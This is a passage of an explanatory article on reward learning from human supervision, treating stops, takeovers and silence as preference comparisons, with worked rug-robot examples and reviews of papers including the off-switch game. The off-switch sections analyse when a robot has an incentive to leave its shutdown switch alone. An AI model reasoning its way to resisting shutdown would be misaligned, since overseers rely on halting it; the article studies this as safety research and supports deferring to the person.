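# What stop commands, takeovers and silence reveal about human preferences

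## What does it mean to treat a stop or a silence as a comparison?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot arm, a simulated car or a program that writes code, works out what a person wants from what the person does. The agent tries to infer a reward function, which is a rule that scores trajectories by how well they serve what the person wants. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions the agent goes through in one run.

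Some evidence about people's preferences comes from asking them questions, and some comes from ordinary supervision. Someone watching an agent can halt it (a stop), take control and act in its place (a takeover), or do neither (silence). Researchers have worked out how to read all three as comparisons between trajectories, almost as if the person had been asked which of two runs was better. Because the person was never asked and never saw both runs, this reading rests on assumptions that an ordinary survey question does not need.

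### Why the agent does not know the reward

Alternatively, a person could write the reward function by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures good egg-scrambling will often reward behaviour nobody wanted.

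Even specialists find it hard to tune a reward function. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to choose eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must touch down between two flags. Five worked without extra help and adjusted their weights about 50 times on average. Agents trained with their final weights landed on the pad in 20% of trials. The other six also saw a running score of how well their weights agreed with an expert's preferences, and their agents landed in 63% of trials. Both percentages are rough because the groups were so small, but most real tasks would need a reward function with more than eight weights.

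Describing the goal in words and letting a language model write the reward function doesn't reliably help either. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tried this with Google's Gemini 3 on pandemic regulation, insulin dosing and highway driving. Even when the model was given an extremely detailed description of the goal, its reward function was often no closer to the true one than the one it wrote with no description.

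### Explicit comparisons, and signals that only resemble them

People can often recognise what they want even when they cannot write it down. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, a person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and marks the better one. The person may also call the clips equal or say that they cannot compare them, and pairs they cannot compare are left out of the data. Contractors needed three to five seconds per answer. The comparison is explicit because both options ran, and the person saw both and knew what the question was.

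Supervision lacks most of this. An agent's continuation is what it would have done from a given moment on if left alone. A stop or a takeover prevents the continuation. Silence lets it happen, at least until the next chance to step in, but then the intervention doesn't take place.

| Signal | What ran | What never ran | Who listed the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit comparison | Both clips | Nothing | The learning system |
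| Stop | The run so far, then a halt | The continuation | Nobody |
| Takeover | The person's own actions | The continuation | Nobody |
| Silence | The continuation | The stop or takeover | Nobody |

Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The paper fills in the missing half of each comparison with the robot's "unexecuted planned continuation", which the robot has in memory, and treats the correction as a preference for the person's trajectory over that plan. But the person could only guess what the robot would do next, and acted on that guess. Some systems narrow the gap between the guess and the plan. For example, the algorithm in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) shows people a forecast of the agent's next states while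 they decide whether to take over.

A takeover records a second trajectory, but a stop does not. Stops typically mark behaviour as unacceptable without indicating what would have been best. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) note in *MAVRL* that stops are widespread in practice, for instance in robot safety systems, but have received little attention as something to learn from.

If coding agents are representative, silence is far more common than stop commands or takeovers. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the company's coding agent Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Newer users had every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. A learning method that ignored silence would therefore discard most of the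 record, but counting each quiet turn as an endorsement would require strong assumptions about what users were doing at the time.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of learning from an off switch goes back to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which analysed a one-move game in which a robot is unsure how useful its action is to a person and treats being switched off as evidence about that usefulness. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) observed that earlier work had not explained how to learn a reward from an "off" command. It extended the idea to agents that act over many steps, and put many other signals into the same form, including demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and the state in which people have left a room. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian,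 Lin and colleagues, 2026) adopts this form to write demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops and corrections as preferences between trajectories.

### Choice sets and groundings

The method of Jeon and colleagues has two parts. The first is the choice set, the options the person is assumed to have chosen among, whether or not anyone listed them. In an explicit comparison, the choice set is the two clips. For a demonstration, it is every trajectory the person could have shown. For a stop, it contains two options, pressing the button and doing nothing, and silence is treated as choosing the second.

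The second ingredient, a grounding, is the rule that maps each option to the trajectory or trajectories it leads to. It is needed because a reward function scores trajectories, not button presses or sentences such as "Do not go over the water". For two clips the rule is trivial, since each clip is already a trajectory. The instruction about water maps to all the routes that stay dry, each equally likely. Doing nothing maps to the agent's continuation, and pressing stop usually maps to freezing, which means staying in the current state for the rest of the run.

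With both ingredients in place, any of these signals can be read as the person's choice of one trajectory over others that were available. The method is so general because the choice set can go unlisted, so people don't have to be shown every option. But as Jeon and colleagues point out, the agent does not observe the set and may get it wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies that error and finds that some kinds of mistake are harmless on average while others are not.

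The Claude Code data illustrate the risk. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 7%, users had received enough help to carry on alone. These users were choosing between more help and continuing the work themselves, which is a different choice set from "this path or no path".

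### The Boltzmann choice rule

People do not always pick the better option, so the agent needs a model of how choices depend on reward. Nearly all of this work uses the Boltzmann choice rule, under which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(beta × reward):

P(choice c) = exp(β · r(c)) / sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over every option c′ in the choice set

In this formula, r(c) is the reward of the trajectory that the grounding assigns to option c. If an option could lead to several trajectories, r(c) is the average reward over them.

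With only two options the formula simplifies, and the difference in reward is all that matters:

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r₁ − r₂)))

Statisticians call this two-option case the Bradley–Terry model. It works like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

The number β is the rationality coefficient, and it expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. At β = 1, an option that is better by one point gets picked 73% of the time, and one that is better by three points 95% of the time. At β = 5 a single point is enough for 99%. As β grows without limit the choice hardens into a constraint: whatever the person chose must have at least as much reward as everything else in the set. (Readers who go back to the off-switch game should know that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues run their β the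 other way, with zero for a perfectly rational person.)

The formula contains β and reward only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves each probability unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. Setting β to 1 amounts to choosing a unit for reward.

That freedom disappears once an agent combines several kinds of signal, because people may be more reliable with one than with another. Most work nevertheless holds β constant. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) argues for fitting β to real data separately for each type of feedback, and reports that overestimating it can severely damage the learned reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary between individual judgements, according to how reliable each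 is likely to be.

Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann rule by starting from a person who settles for good enough, falling short of the best option by some average amount. Of all the patterns of choice with that average shortfall, the Boltzmann rule is the one that adds no further assumptions. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the same rule from two conditions. Better options must be more likely to be chosen, and the relative odds of two options may depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is available. But the proof needs at least three options, and a person choosing between stopping and doing nothing has only two. With two options, any curve that rises with the difference in value satisfies the conditions. Pitis also intends the conditions as a standard for how artificial agents should choose, and doesn't claim that people meet them.

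So for stops and silences, the Boltzmann curve is more a sensible default than a finding, and researchers do depart from it. Wang uses the cumulative normal curve, which has a similar S-shape. Christiano and colleagues keep the Boltzmann form but add a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better. With this change, the far worse clip is still chosen one time in twenty.

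### From a choice to a belief

The choice rule runs from reward to behaviour. The agent needs to go in the opposite direction, and Bayes' rule takes it there:

P(reward function | choice) is proportional to P(choice | reward function) × P(reward function)

The last factor is what the agent believed beforehand. The agent then gives more weight to reward functions under which the observed choice was likely, and less to the others. The exact calculation is infeasible for a reward function with thousands of parameters, so practical systems approximate it or look only for the best-fitting reward function.

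When only two hypotheses are in play, one number carries all the evidence. The likelihood ratio says how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a person compares two clips that are identical except that in one of them the robot spends a single step on a rug. Hypothesis A is that each step on the rug costs 3 points, and hypothesis B is that the rug costs nothing. The person picks the clip without the rug. With β = 1:

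- Under A, the probability of that pick is 0.95.
- Under B, it is 0.50.

The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.50, or about 1.9 in favour of A. An agent that began at even odds should now assign A a probability of about 66%.

If the person had picked the rug clip, the probabilities would have been 0.05 and 0.50, a ratio of more than 10 in favour of B. Two answers to the same question can therefore provide evidence of very different strength, because someone indifferent to rugs will avoid the rug clip half the time by chance, but someone who dislikes rugs will rarely choose it.

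Ratios from separate choices multiply, so picking the rug-free clip twice would give a ratio of about 3.6. This holds only if the choices are independent given the reward function, which is more plausible for unrelated pairs of clips than for successive moments of one run.

### The robot and the rug

The same two hypotheses apply to a longer example. A person is supervising a robot on a ten-step route to a goal. The robot has just finished step 4, and the rug lies across three of the six remaining steps.

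| Remaining route | Reward under A (rug costs 3 per step) | Reward under B (rug costs nothing) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5, free | 0 | 0 |
| Steps 6 to 8, across the rug | −9 | 0 |
| Step 9, free | 0 | 0 |
| Step 10, the goal | +4 | +4 |
| **Whole continuation** | **−5** | **+4** |
| **Standing still instead** | **0** | **0** |

The table omits the first four steps because they are part of every option still open to the person. They add the same amount to each option, and the choice rule depends only on the differences between options. For now, we assume that the person watches throughout and correctly foresees the route. We also assume that the person knows whether the rug matters and the robot does not.

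## What does a stop say about the path the agent would have taken?

The simplest case involves a single action instead of a whole route. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either switches it off or lets it go ahead. Being off is worth zero, and only the person knows what the action is worth, though they cannot spell out the utility function behind that judgement.

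### The one-move game

A rational person allows the action if its value is zero or more, and otherwise presses the switch. The robot therefore learns the sign of the value from the person's choice, and nothing else. Suppose its initial belief about the value is a standard normal distribution, which is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A stop rules out the right half of the curve and permission rules out the left half:

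E[value | stop] = −√(2/π) ≈ −0.80

E[value | permission] = +√(2/π) ≈ +0.80

The robot's estimate starts at zero and moves the same distance either way, so here the two signals are equal and opposite evidence.

The same arithmetic gives the robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. Acting at once has an expected value of zero, and so does switching itself off. If it waits, the person allows the action half the time, when it is worth 0.80 on average, and stops it the other half, so waiting is worth 0.40. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never the worse choice if the person is rational, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They contrast the person with lightning that hits the switch. Lightning is no more likely to strike when the action is bad, so a shutdown it causes is no evidence that the action is bad.

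The symmetry depends on where the bell curve is centred. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the robot start from any belief. They need only the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and how often the person chooses correctly in each case. A robot that proposes actions it expects to be useful might start from a curve centred on +1. A stop then lowers its estimate by 1.53 points, to −0.53, while permission raises it by only 0.29, to 1.29.

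Mistakes weaken both signals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who follows the Boltzmann curve, and so errs mostly when little is at stake. With β = 1 and the robot's prior again centred on zero, its estimate moves to about −0.41 after a stop and +0.41 without one. Wängberg and colleagues let the person pick the worse option with a probability that doesn't depend on the stakes, and at 10% the estimates are −0.64 and +0.64. They also allow different error rates for good and bad actions, as when the person sometimes isn't watching, and the two estimates are then no longer symmetric. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person also decides based on a noisy version of the utility, and the robot can learn about that utility beforehand from a set of stated preferences.

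All of these versions assume that the person knows at least as much as the robot about what the action will do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which.

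| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Person runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Person runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a person on version 1.0 expects the code to lose 1 point on average and says no, while a person on version 2.0 expects it to earn 2 points and says yes. Now suppose the assistant is holding the code for 1.0. If the person refuses, they run 1.0, and the code would have earned 3 points. If they give permission, they run 2.0, and the code will lose a point. A refusal therefore shows that the code would have helped, and permission shows that it will do harm, which is the reverse of the usual reading, although the person has made no mistake. The pair do best if the assistant runs the code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for 2.0. This earns 1.75 points on average, compared with 1 point if the assistant always asks.

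So even when a perfectly rational person stops the agent, the stop shows only that the action looked worse than the agent being off, given what the person knew. In the rug example, we set this problem aside for now by assuming that the person foresees the route correctly.

### A stop partway along a route

Jeon and colleagues carry the game over to an agent that is partway through a run. The person's two options, to have the agent freeze now or to let it complete its planned trajectory, share the steps that the agent has already taken. If we write "past" for the reward of those steps, the Boltzmann rule gives:

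P(stop) = exp(β · (past + freezing)) / [exp(β · (past + freezing)) + exp(β · (past + continuation))]

The factor exp(β · past) appears in every term and divides out:

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (freezing − continuation)))

Only the comparison between freezing and the continuation is left, because the reward adds up step by step. This would not hold if the reward depended on the whole run, as when a wall should be either fully painted or left alone.

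In this model, a stop is therefore never a judgment of what the agent has already done. If a robot knocks over a vase and its owner hits the stop button in anger, the robot will count the stop against whatever it was going to do next.

In the rug example, the continuation after step 4 is worth −5 under hypothesis A (the rug costs 3 points per step) and +4 under hypothesis B (the rug costs nothing), while standing still is worth 0. With β = 1:

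- Under A, P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5)) ≈ 0.993.
- Under B, P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(4)) ≈ 0.018.

The likelihood ratio is about 55 to 1 in favour of A, so a robot that began at even odds should now be 98% sure that the rug matters.

That is far stronger than the ratio of 1.9 from the explicit comparison of two clips, because someone indifferent to rugs loses nothing by picking the rug-free clip but gives up a goal worth 4 points by stopping the robot. If the goal were worth nothing, the ratio for a stop would fall to about 2. The strong conclusion about the rug therefore depends on already knowing how much the person wants the robot to arrive.

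### What standing still is worth

Giving "off" a value of zero is a convention in the one-move game, but over a longer run it is a substantive assumption, because the reward function that scores the route also scores every step the agent spends standing still. A robot that stops in a corridor may block it, and a delivery that never arrives is also a loss.

Suppose, then, that each step of standing still costs 1 point under both hypotheses. Six steps remain, so freezing is now worth −6.

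| | Probability under A | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standing still is free** | | | |
| Stop | 0.993 | 0.018 | 55 for A |
| Silence | 0.007 | 0.982 | 147 for B |
| **Standing still costs 1 per step** | | | |
| Stop | 0.269 | 0.000045 | 5,900 for A |
| Silence | 0.731 | 0.99995 | 1.4 for B |

Stops are now rarer and much stronger evidence, while silence provides almost no evidence. If a robot starts at even odds that the rug is harmless, a silent run should raise its confidence to only 58%, instead of 99% as before.

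The ratio for a stop multiplied by the ratio for silence is about 8,100 in both halves of the table. That is exp(9), where 9 is the difference in points between the continuation's values under the two hypotheses. As long as standing still is worth the same under both hypotheses, changing that value does not change the product. It only makes one signal stronger evidence and the other weaker. When halting does little harm, people stop the agent over small problems, so their silence is strong evidence. They put up with more when halting is more disruptive, so a stop then indicates a serious problem.

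The robot learns less overall when halting carries a high penalty, because the informative signal hardly ever arrives. The robot starts from even odds, so one bit of information would settle the question completely. One run provides about 0.91 bits on average when standing still carries no penalty, but 0.15 bits when the penalty is 1 point per step.

The figure of 5,900 is suspect, though, because a stop is a mistake under both hypotheses. Freezing scores −6, so even a person who minds the rug would rather let the robot cross it, at −5. The ratio therefore compares a small mistake with a very large one. A perfectly reliable person would never stop the robot here, and if one did, the robot should conclude that both hypotheses are wrong. Perhaps the penalty for the rug is more than 3 points a step, or the penalty for standing still is less than 1.

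Ratios this large also shrink if people sometimes press buttons for no reason. With the 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues allowed for, the 5,900 falls to about 6 and the 55 to about 14. If a designer leaves out accidental presses, the agent will treat a single one as almost conclusive evidence.

The ratio for a stop also depends heavily on β. If standing still carries no penalty, the ratio is about 8 assuming β = 0.5 and nearly 500 million assuming β = 5. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* proves that, when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability that the model assigns to that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. It recommends erring on the low side when β is hard to estimate.

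### When halting is dangerous

Some machines, such as a humanoid robot in mid-stride, cannot simply freeze. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, point out that forcing such a robot to stop upright can be worse than a controlled fall. They trained a controller to bring a Unitree G1 humanoid to a standstill. In simulation, it succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second, and the limit of recovery was around 2 to 3 metres per second.

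Stops fail much more often at some moments than these averages suggest. In another test, the researchers triggered the stop near the most dangerous point of each of 59 movement clips, ten times per clip. The stop failed in all 30 trials of the clips that their system had rated most dangerous. Their solution is to have the robot estimate whether it can still stop, and go limp in a controlled way if it can't.

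In reward learning, the grounding of a stop on such a machine should be a mixture of standing safely and falling over, and the person considers the average reward. Suppose that a fall loses 100 points and follows 3.6% of stops. Pressing the button then loses 3.6 points on average. If our rug robot were this humanoid, the ratio for a stop would be about 1,600 and the ratio for silence about 5. A stop at a full run is much more likely to cause a fall, so a supervisor might allow almost anything short of a collision, and the robot should treat silence as very weak evidence that its path is acceptable.

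These inferences depend on what the person believes about the danger of stopping. An operator who thinks the red button is always safe will press it freely, even when stopping is dangerous. A robot that knows the true risk, and assumes the operator does too, will then greatly overestimate how bad the operator thought its path was.

Where the agent halts also matters, and the freezing model can get this badly wrong. Suppose the person stops the robot two steps later, just after its first step onto the rug. Four steps remain, and standing still carries no penalty except on the rug. Under A, continuing is worth −2: two more steps on the rug, one step with no penalty, and the goal. Freezing means standing on the rug for four steps, which is worth −12. Under this model, a person who hates the rug would therefore hardly ever stop the robot there. Under B, the probability of a stop is still 0.018.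 The formula thus gives a ratio of nearly 400 in favour of the rug being harmless, because the person stopped the robot on it.

Hardly anyone would read the stop that way, because a person who stops a robot on a rug expects to move it off the rug. One remedy is to end the trajectory at the stop and count everything afterwards as zero. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* treats stops this way, in a model where the person chooses the stopping time. If the person simply chooses between stopping and continuing, cutting off the trajectory changes the ratio to about 49 in favour of A, which is the sensible direction. But it also assumes that halting does no harm, so it is the wrong choice for a running humanoid or a car on a motorway.

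### What a stop leaves open

A stop from a reliable person shows that continuing would have been worse than halting. Jeon and colleagues go further in their introduction, suggesting that a robot switched off in a panic should infer that "whatever it was about to do has a tragically low reward". Their mathematics doesn't support "tragically", because continuations worth −5 and −500 are both worse than halting, and the person would press the same button in either case. The panic might be informative, but the model doesn't include it.

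The size of a loss matters when an agent has to take risks. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky action either wins some number of points or loses 10, with equal probability. People who never make mistakes will prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the win is worth 1 point or 1,000. The risky action is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10 points, and no number of these preferences will show whether it does.

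Noise in a person's choices can help here. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that unlimited comparisons by a Boltzmann-noisy person reveal the sizes of rewards as well as their order, because the person errs more often when two options are closer in value. The paper notes that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. It also requires repeated choices, which is a problem for stops. If standing still is worth 0 and β = 1, a person would let a continuation worth −5 go ahead about once in 150 occasions, and one worth −10 about once in 22,000. To tell the two apart, the agent would have to attempt the same bad behaviour hundreds of times.

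A stop also doesn't show which part of the continuation was bad. Under a third hypothesis, the rug is harmless but step 9 takes the robot past a sleeping child, which loses 9 points. The continuation is again worth −5, so the probability of a stop is 0.993, the same as under A. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore 1, and a hundred more stops at the same point on the same route would not change it. To tell them apart, the robot needs a route that crosses the rug without passing the child.

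We learn least from a stop about what the robot should have done instead. The person might have wanted a detour around the rug, a different goal, or no trip at all. If the person could also have corrected the robot's path, their choice to stop it is itself informative. When stops are the only data, they will always be consistent with a reward function that penalizes every step the agent takes, and an agent that learned this function would do nothing.

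*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes emergency stops as a supplement to other feedback, insufficient on their own for learning a reward function. It also cites a robot that learned to navigate from this kind of signal. These two points are compatible if the robot has some other reason to keep moving, since stops can then teach it where not to go.

### How stops compare with other feedback

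Larian and colleagues have made the most direct comparison of stops with other signals. They assume that reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether a cell contains lava, and that the teacher never makes a mistake. Each piece of feedback then rules out the sets of weights that are inconsistent with it. The fewer sets remain, the more the agent has learned.

Their main result about stops is a lemma that a stop can constrain the weights only of features on the trajectory the agent was following, including the part it never reached. If a robot's route crosses a rug and goes nowhere near the stairs, no stop on that route can show whether the stairs are dangerous. An explicit comparison of two clips can, because one of them can include the stairs.

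The researchers then measured how much each signal narrows the range of possible weights. They used a small grid with two kinds of cell, drew queries at random, and repeated this 100 times. After five queries, stops had left the most ambiguity, followed by corrections, comparisons and demonstrations. The order was the same for every number of queries from 1 to 20. By 20 queries, comparisons left almost as little ambiguity as demonstrations, but the ambiguity left by stops had levelled off early, with a wide range of weights still possible.

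The paper attributes this plateau to the lemma. But the lemma can explain little in this grid, because any route that crosses both kinds of cell already contains every feature. Repetition, which the paper also mentions, is a better explanation. Each stop supplies a single constraint, and successive stops tend to rule out much the same weights.

In a grid with lava, agents that learned from stops performed better in new layouts than agents that learned from comparisons when the queries were random. The true reward function subtracted 8 points for being on lava, 2 for being next to it, and smaller amounts for distance from the goal and for each step. Two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch lava, so most of the comparisons were wasted. The stops clustered at the moments when the agent was about to step into lava.

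The researchers also counted how many layouts a teacher must use to convey everything the full set of training layouts could. An algorithm first chose the most useful layouts, then the most useful queries within them.

| Feedback | Plain grid | Lava grid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Stops | 5.8 | 12.0 | 8.9 |

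With randomly chosen queries, stops needed 6.9 layouts in the plain grid, fewer than comparisons or corrections, and 15.0 in the lava grid, more than any other type of feedback. They also needed the most on average. The paper concludes that stops need the most layouts because each one is tied to a single trajectory, but that ranking doesn't hold in the plain grid.

The main text and the appendix also differ on performance. The main text describes near-zero losses in the lava grid for every type of feedback when the algorithm selects the queries, but the appendix, which maps 50 lava layouts, gives an average loss of 0.188 for stops and zero for the other three types. The simulated teacher never erred, so these figures are a best case for stops, and real supervisors would presumably do worse.

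Two details of the theory need correcting, and the first is the definition of a stop. Larian and colleagues define it as freezing until the run would have ended, but they state their results for a trajectory that is cut off. Their proof of the lemma uses a third version, in which the agent stays frozen forever. The lemma holds in all three cases, because the cell where the agent halts is on the trajectory. But which reward functions a given stop rules out depends on the version. Suppose the reward function subtracts 1 point for each step spent standing still. Halting our rug robot after step 4 then loses nothing under the cut-off version and about 6 points under the definition. Under the proof's version, with future rewards discounted by 1% per step, it loses about 100 points, so no sensible person would ever press the button.

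The other, more serious detail is in the paper's proof that unlimited comparisons always narrow down the reward function further than unlimited stops. The proof uses the set of weights consistent with every possible stop. As written, the definition of this set requires halting to be at least as good as continuing at every moment of every trajectory, including the best ones. The true reward function usually would not meet this requirement. For example, if the rug is harmless, continuing is worth 4 points more than halting, so the definition excludes the true weights. The definition for comparisons avoids this problem by including only pairs that the true reward function ranks in the stated order.

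Stops need the same condition. A constraint should count only where halting earns more than continuing under the true reward function, because a perfect teacher would press the button only then. If this condition holds and the agent could actually have produced the halted trajectory, every stop is a special case of a comparison. It follows, as the paper concludes, that no number of stops can constrain the reward function more tightly than the full set of comparisons.

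## What does the moment of stopping add?

A person who can stop the robot after step 4 can also stop it after step 5. In the model of Jeon and colleagues, the person chooses between freezing the robot now and letting it finish the route, with no later chance to stop it. The model therefore treats silence as acceptance of the entire remaining route, although the person has accepted only one more step.

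### Waiting keeps the button within reach

Suppose hypothesis A is true and each step on the rug loses 3 points. The robot has finished step 4, and step 5 is free floor. Pressing stop now is worth 0, and so is letting the robot take step 5 and pressing stop at the edge of the rug. A perfectly reliable person who hates the rug therefore has no reason to prefer either, and may well stay silent after step 4. But the freeze-or-continue model gives that silence a probability of 0.7% under A.

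Waiting becomes strictly better when the person expects to learn something. Suppose the robot turns aside at the edge half the time, onto a free path that also reaches the goal, and the person can see which way it is heading before it touches the rug. If the person had to make a final decision after step 4, letting the robot go on would be worth half of +4 plus half of −5, or −0.5. Stopping it would be worth 0, so they should stop it. If they can wait, they let the robot finish when it turns aside and stop it when it doesn't, which is worth half of +4 plus half of 0, or 2 points. Economists call the difference, 2 points here, the option value of waiting.

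Waiting also has drawbacks, because the person has to keep watching and may react too slowly at the edge. Someone with slow reactions or a fast robot has good reason to press early. But if stopping later is easy, early silence is weak evidence that the person likes where the robot is going.

### Working back from the end of the run

To include the later chances, we start at the end of the run and work backwards. Let V(t) be the value of the situation after step t while the person can still stop the robot, F(t) the value of freezing there for the rest of the run, and r(t+1) the reward for the next step. For a perfectly reliable person:

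V(t) = the larger of F(t) and r(t+1) + V(t+1)

This is the optimal-stopping recursion. It differs from the freeze-or-continue model only in comparing F(t) with the reward of one more step plus the value of deciding again afterwards, instead of with the reward of the whole remaining route.

Under A, the recursion gives V(9) = 4, V(8) = 4, V(7) = 1 and V(6) = −2. Once the robot is on the rug, it is best to let it cross, because freezing it there would lose 3 points per step. At the edge, V(5) is the larger of 0 and −5, so the person stops the robot. One step earlier, stopping and continuing are both worth 0.

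For a person who makes mistakes, we can add a small random nudge to each option at each moment, which the person feels and the robot can't see. If the nudges follow a particular bell-like distribution, called the Gumbel, each decision follows the Boltzmann rule and the maximum turns into a smoother function:

V(t) = (1/β) · ln[exp(β · F(t)) + exp(β · (r(t+1) + V(t+1)))]

P(stop after step t, if not stopped before) = exp(β · (F(t) − V(t)))

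With β = 1, the evidence in the rug example changes as follows.

| Model and moment | Signal | Probability under A | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze-or-continue, after step 4 | Stop | 0.993 | 0.018 | 55 for A |
| | Silence | 0.007 | 0.982 | 147 for B |
| Recursion, after step 4 | Stop | 0.498 | 0.017 | 30 for A |
| | Silence | 0.502 | 0.983 | 2 for B |
| Recursion, after step 5 | Stop | 0.993 | 0.017 | 59 for A |
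| | Silence | 0.007 | 0.983 | 144 for B |

Nearly all the evidence from silence now comes at the edge of the rug, the last moment when a stop could still prevent the damage. An agent that applied the freeze-or-continue model after step 4 and again after step 5 would count one decision twice. It would multiply 147 by 147 and conclude that the rug was harmless at odds of more than 21,000 to 1, whereas the recursion gives about 280 to 1 for the same two silences.

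### Bus engines and hidden costs

Economists fitted models of this kind to real people long before anyone applied them to robots. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. An old engine costs more to maintain, and replacing it costs a lump sum but resets the mileage. When Zurcher kept an engine, he could still replace it later, just as a supervisor who stays silent can still issue a stop later.

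The method has two nested loops. The outer loop sets trial values for the costs. The inner loop solves the recursion for those values and computes how likely Zurcher's actual decisions would have been, and the outer loop then adjusts the values. A robot could do the same with candidate reward functions and a record of stops and silences.

This method needs the random nudges. Shum's *Lecture notes* on the model explain that without them, Zurcher would replace every engine at the same mileage. The model then couldn't explain why he replaced one engine at, say, 20,000 miles and kept another with the same mileage. It also couldn't explain why a supervisor stops a robot on Monday but lets it pass in the same situation on Tuesday.

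Zurcher's records don't firmly establish that people look ahead in this way. They fit a model of a manager who weighed future months almost as heavily as the present one better than a model of a manager who ignored the future. But the p-value for rejecting the short-sighted model was 0.053, and it rises to 0.078 after correcting two kinds of error in the original analysis. Zurcher was also a professional with months to think. A person deciding whether to press a red button has perhaps a second, so we shouldn't assume that the recursion describes them well.

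Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much an observer could learn from someone who stops optimally. In their model, a person doesn't know the true state of affairs and gathers noisy evidence about it. Each further observation has a cost. When the person stops, they choose a final action, whose cost depends on the true state. The observer sees the true state and the final action, but not the person's evidence.

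Their central theorem, which builds on earlier work in economics, reduces the problem to two sets of inequalities. The first requires that no other final action would have been better, given what the person's action reveals about their beliefs. The second requires that the person could not have lowered their total costs by swapping strategies between environments. If some set of costs satisfies all the inequalities, the behaviour is consistent with optimal stopping, at least among the strategies the observer has seen. Otherwise, no costs of this kind can explain it.

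The observer needs at least two environments with different stopping costs, such as a quiet corridor, where halting a robot bothers nobody, and a busy one. Even with unlimited data, the result is a range of possible costs that all explain the behaviour equally well. More environments narrow the range.

The method gets all its information from which final action the person chose, and none from when they stopped. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) restates the theorem and notes that it is the same as the theorem for a single decision, except that the person minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward. The method is a poor fit for a plain stop button because, with only one final action available, any costs satisfy the inequalities. It would suit a supervisor who has to end each inspection by either halting the robot or signing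 it off as safe. For an ordinary stop, we need a model in which the timing carries information.

### Choosing the stopping time in advance

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* proposes a simple one. The person sees the robot's whole plan and picks the moment at which it should end, and no reward accrues after that. With r(0:t) as the reward for the first t steps and T as the last step:

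P(stop after step t) = exp(β · r(0:t)) / sum of exp(β · r(0:k)) over every k from 0 to T

Stopping after the last step means letting the robot finish. Because the person could also have stopped the robot during the first four steps, the rewards for those steps now matter, and we take them to be zero. With β = 1, the sums for the rug example are:

| Stop after step | Total under A | Exponential | Total under B | Exponential |
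|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 0 each | 6 × 1 | 0 each | 6 × 1 |
| 6 | −3 | 0.050 | 0 | 1 |
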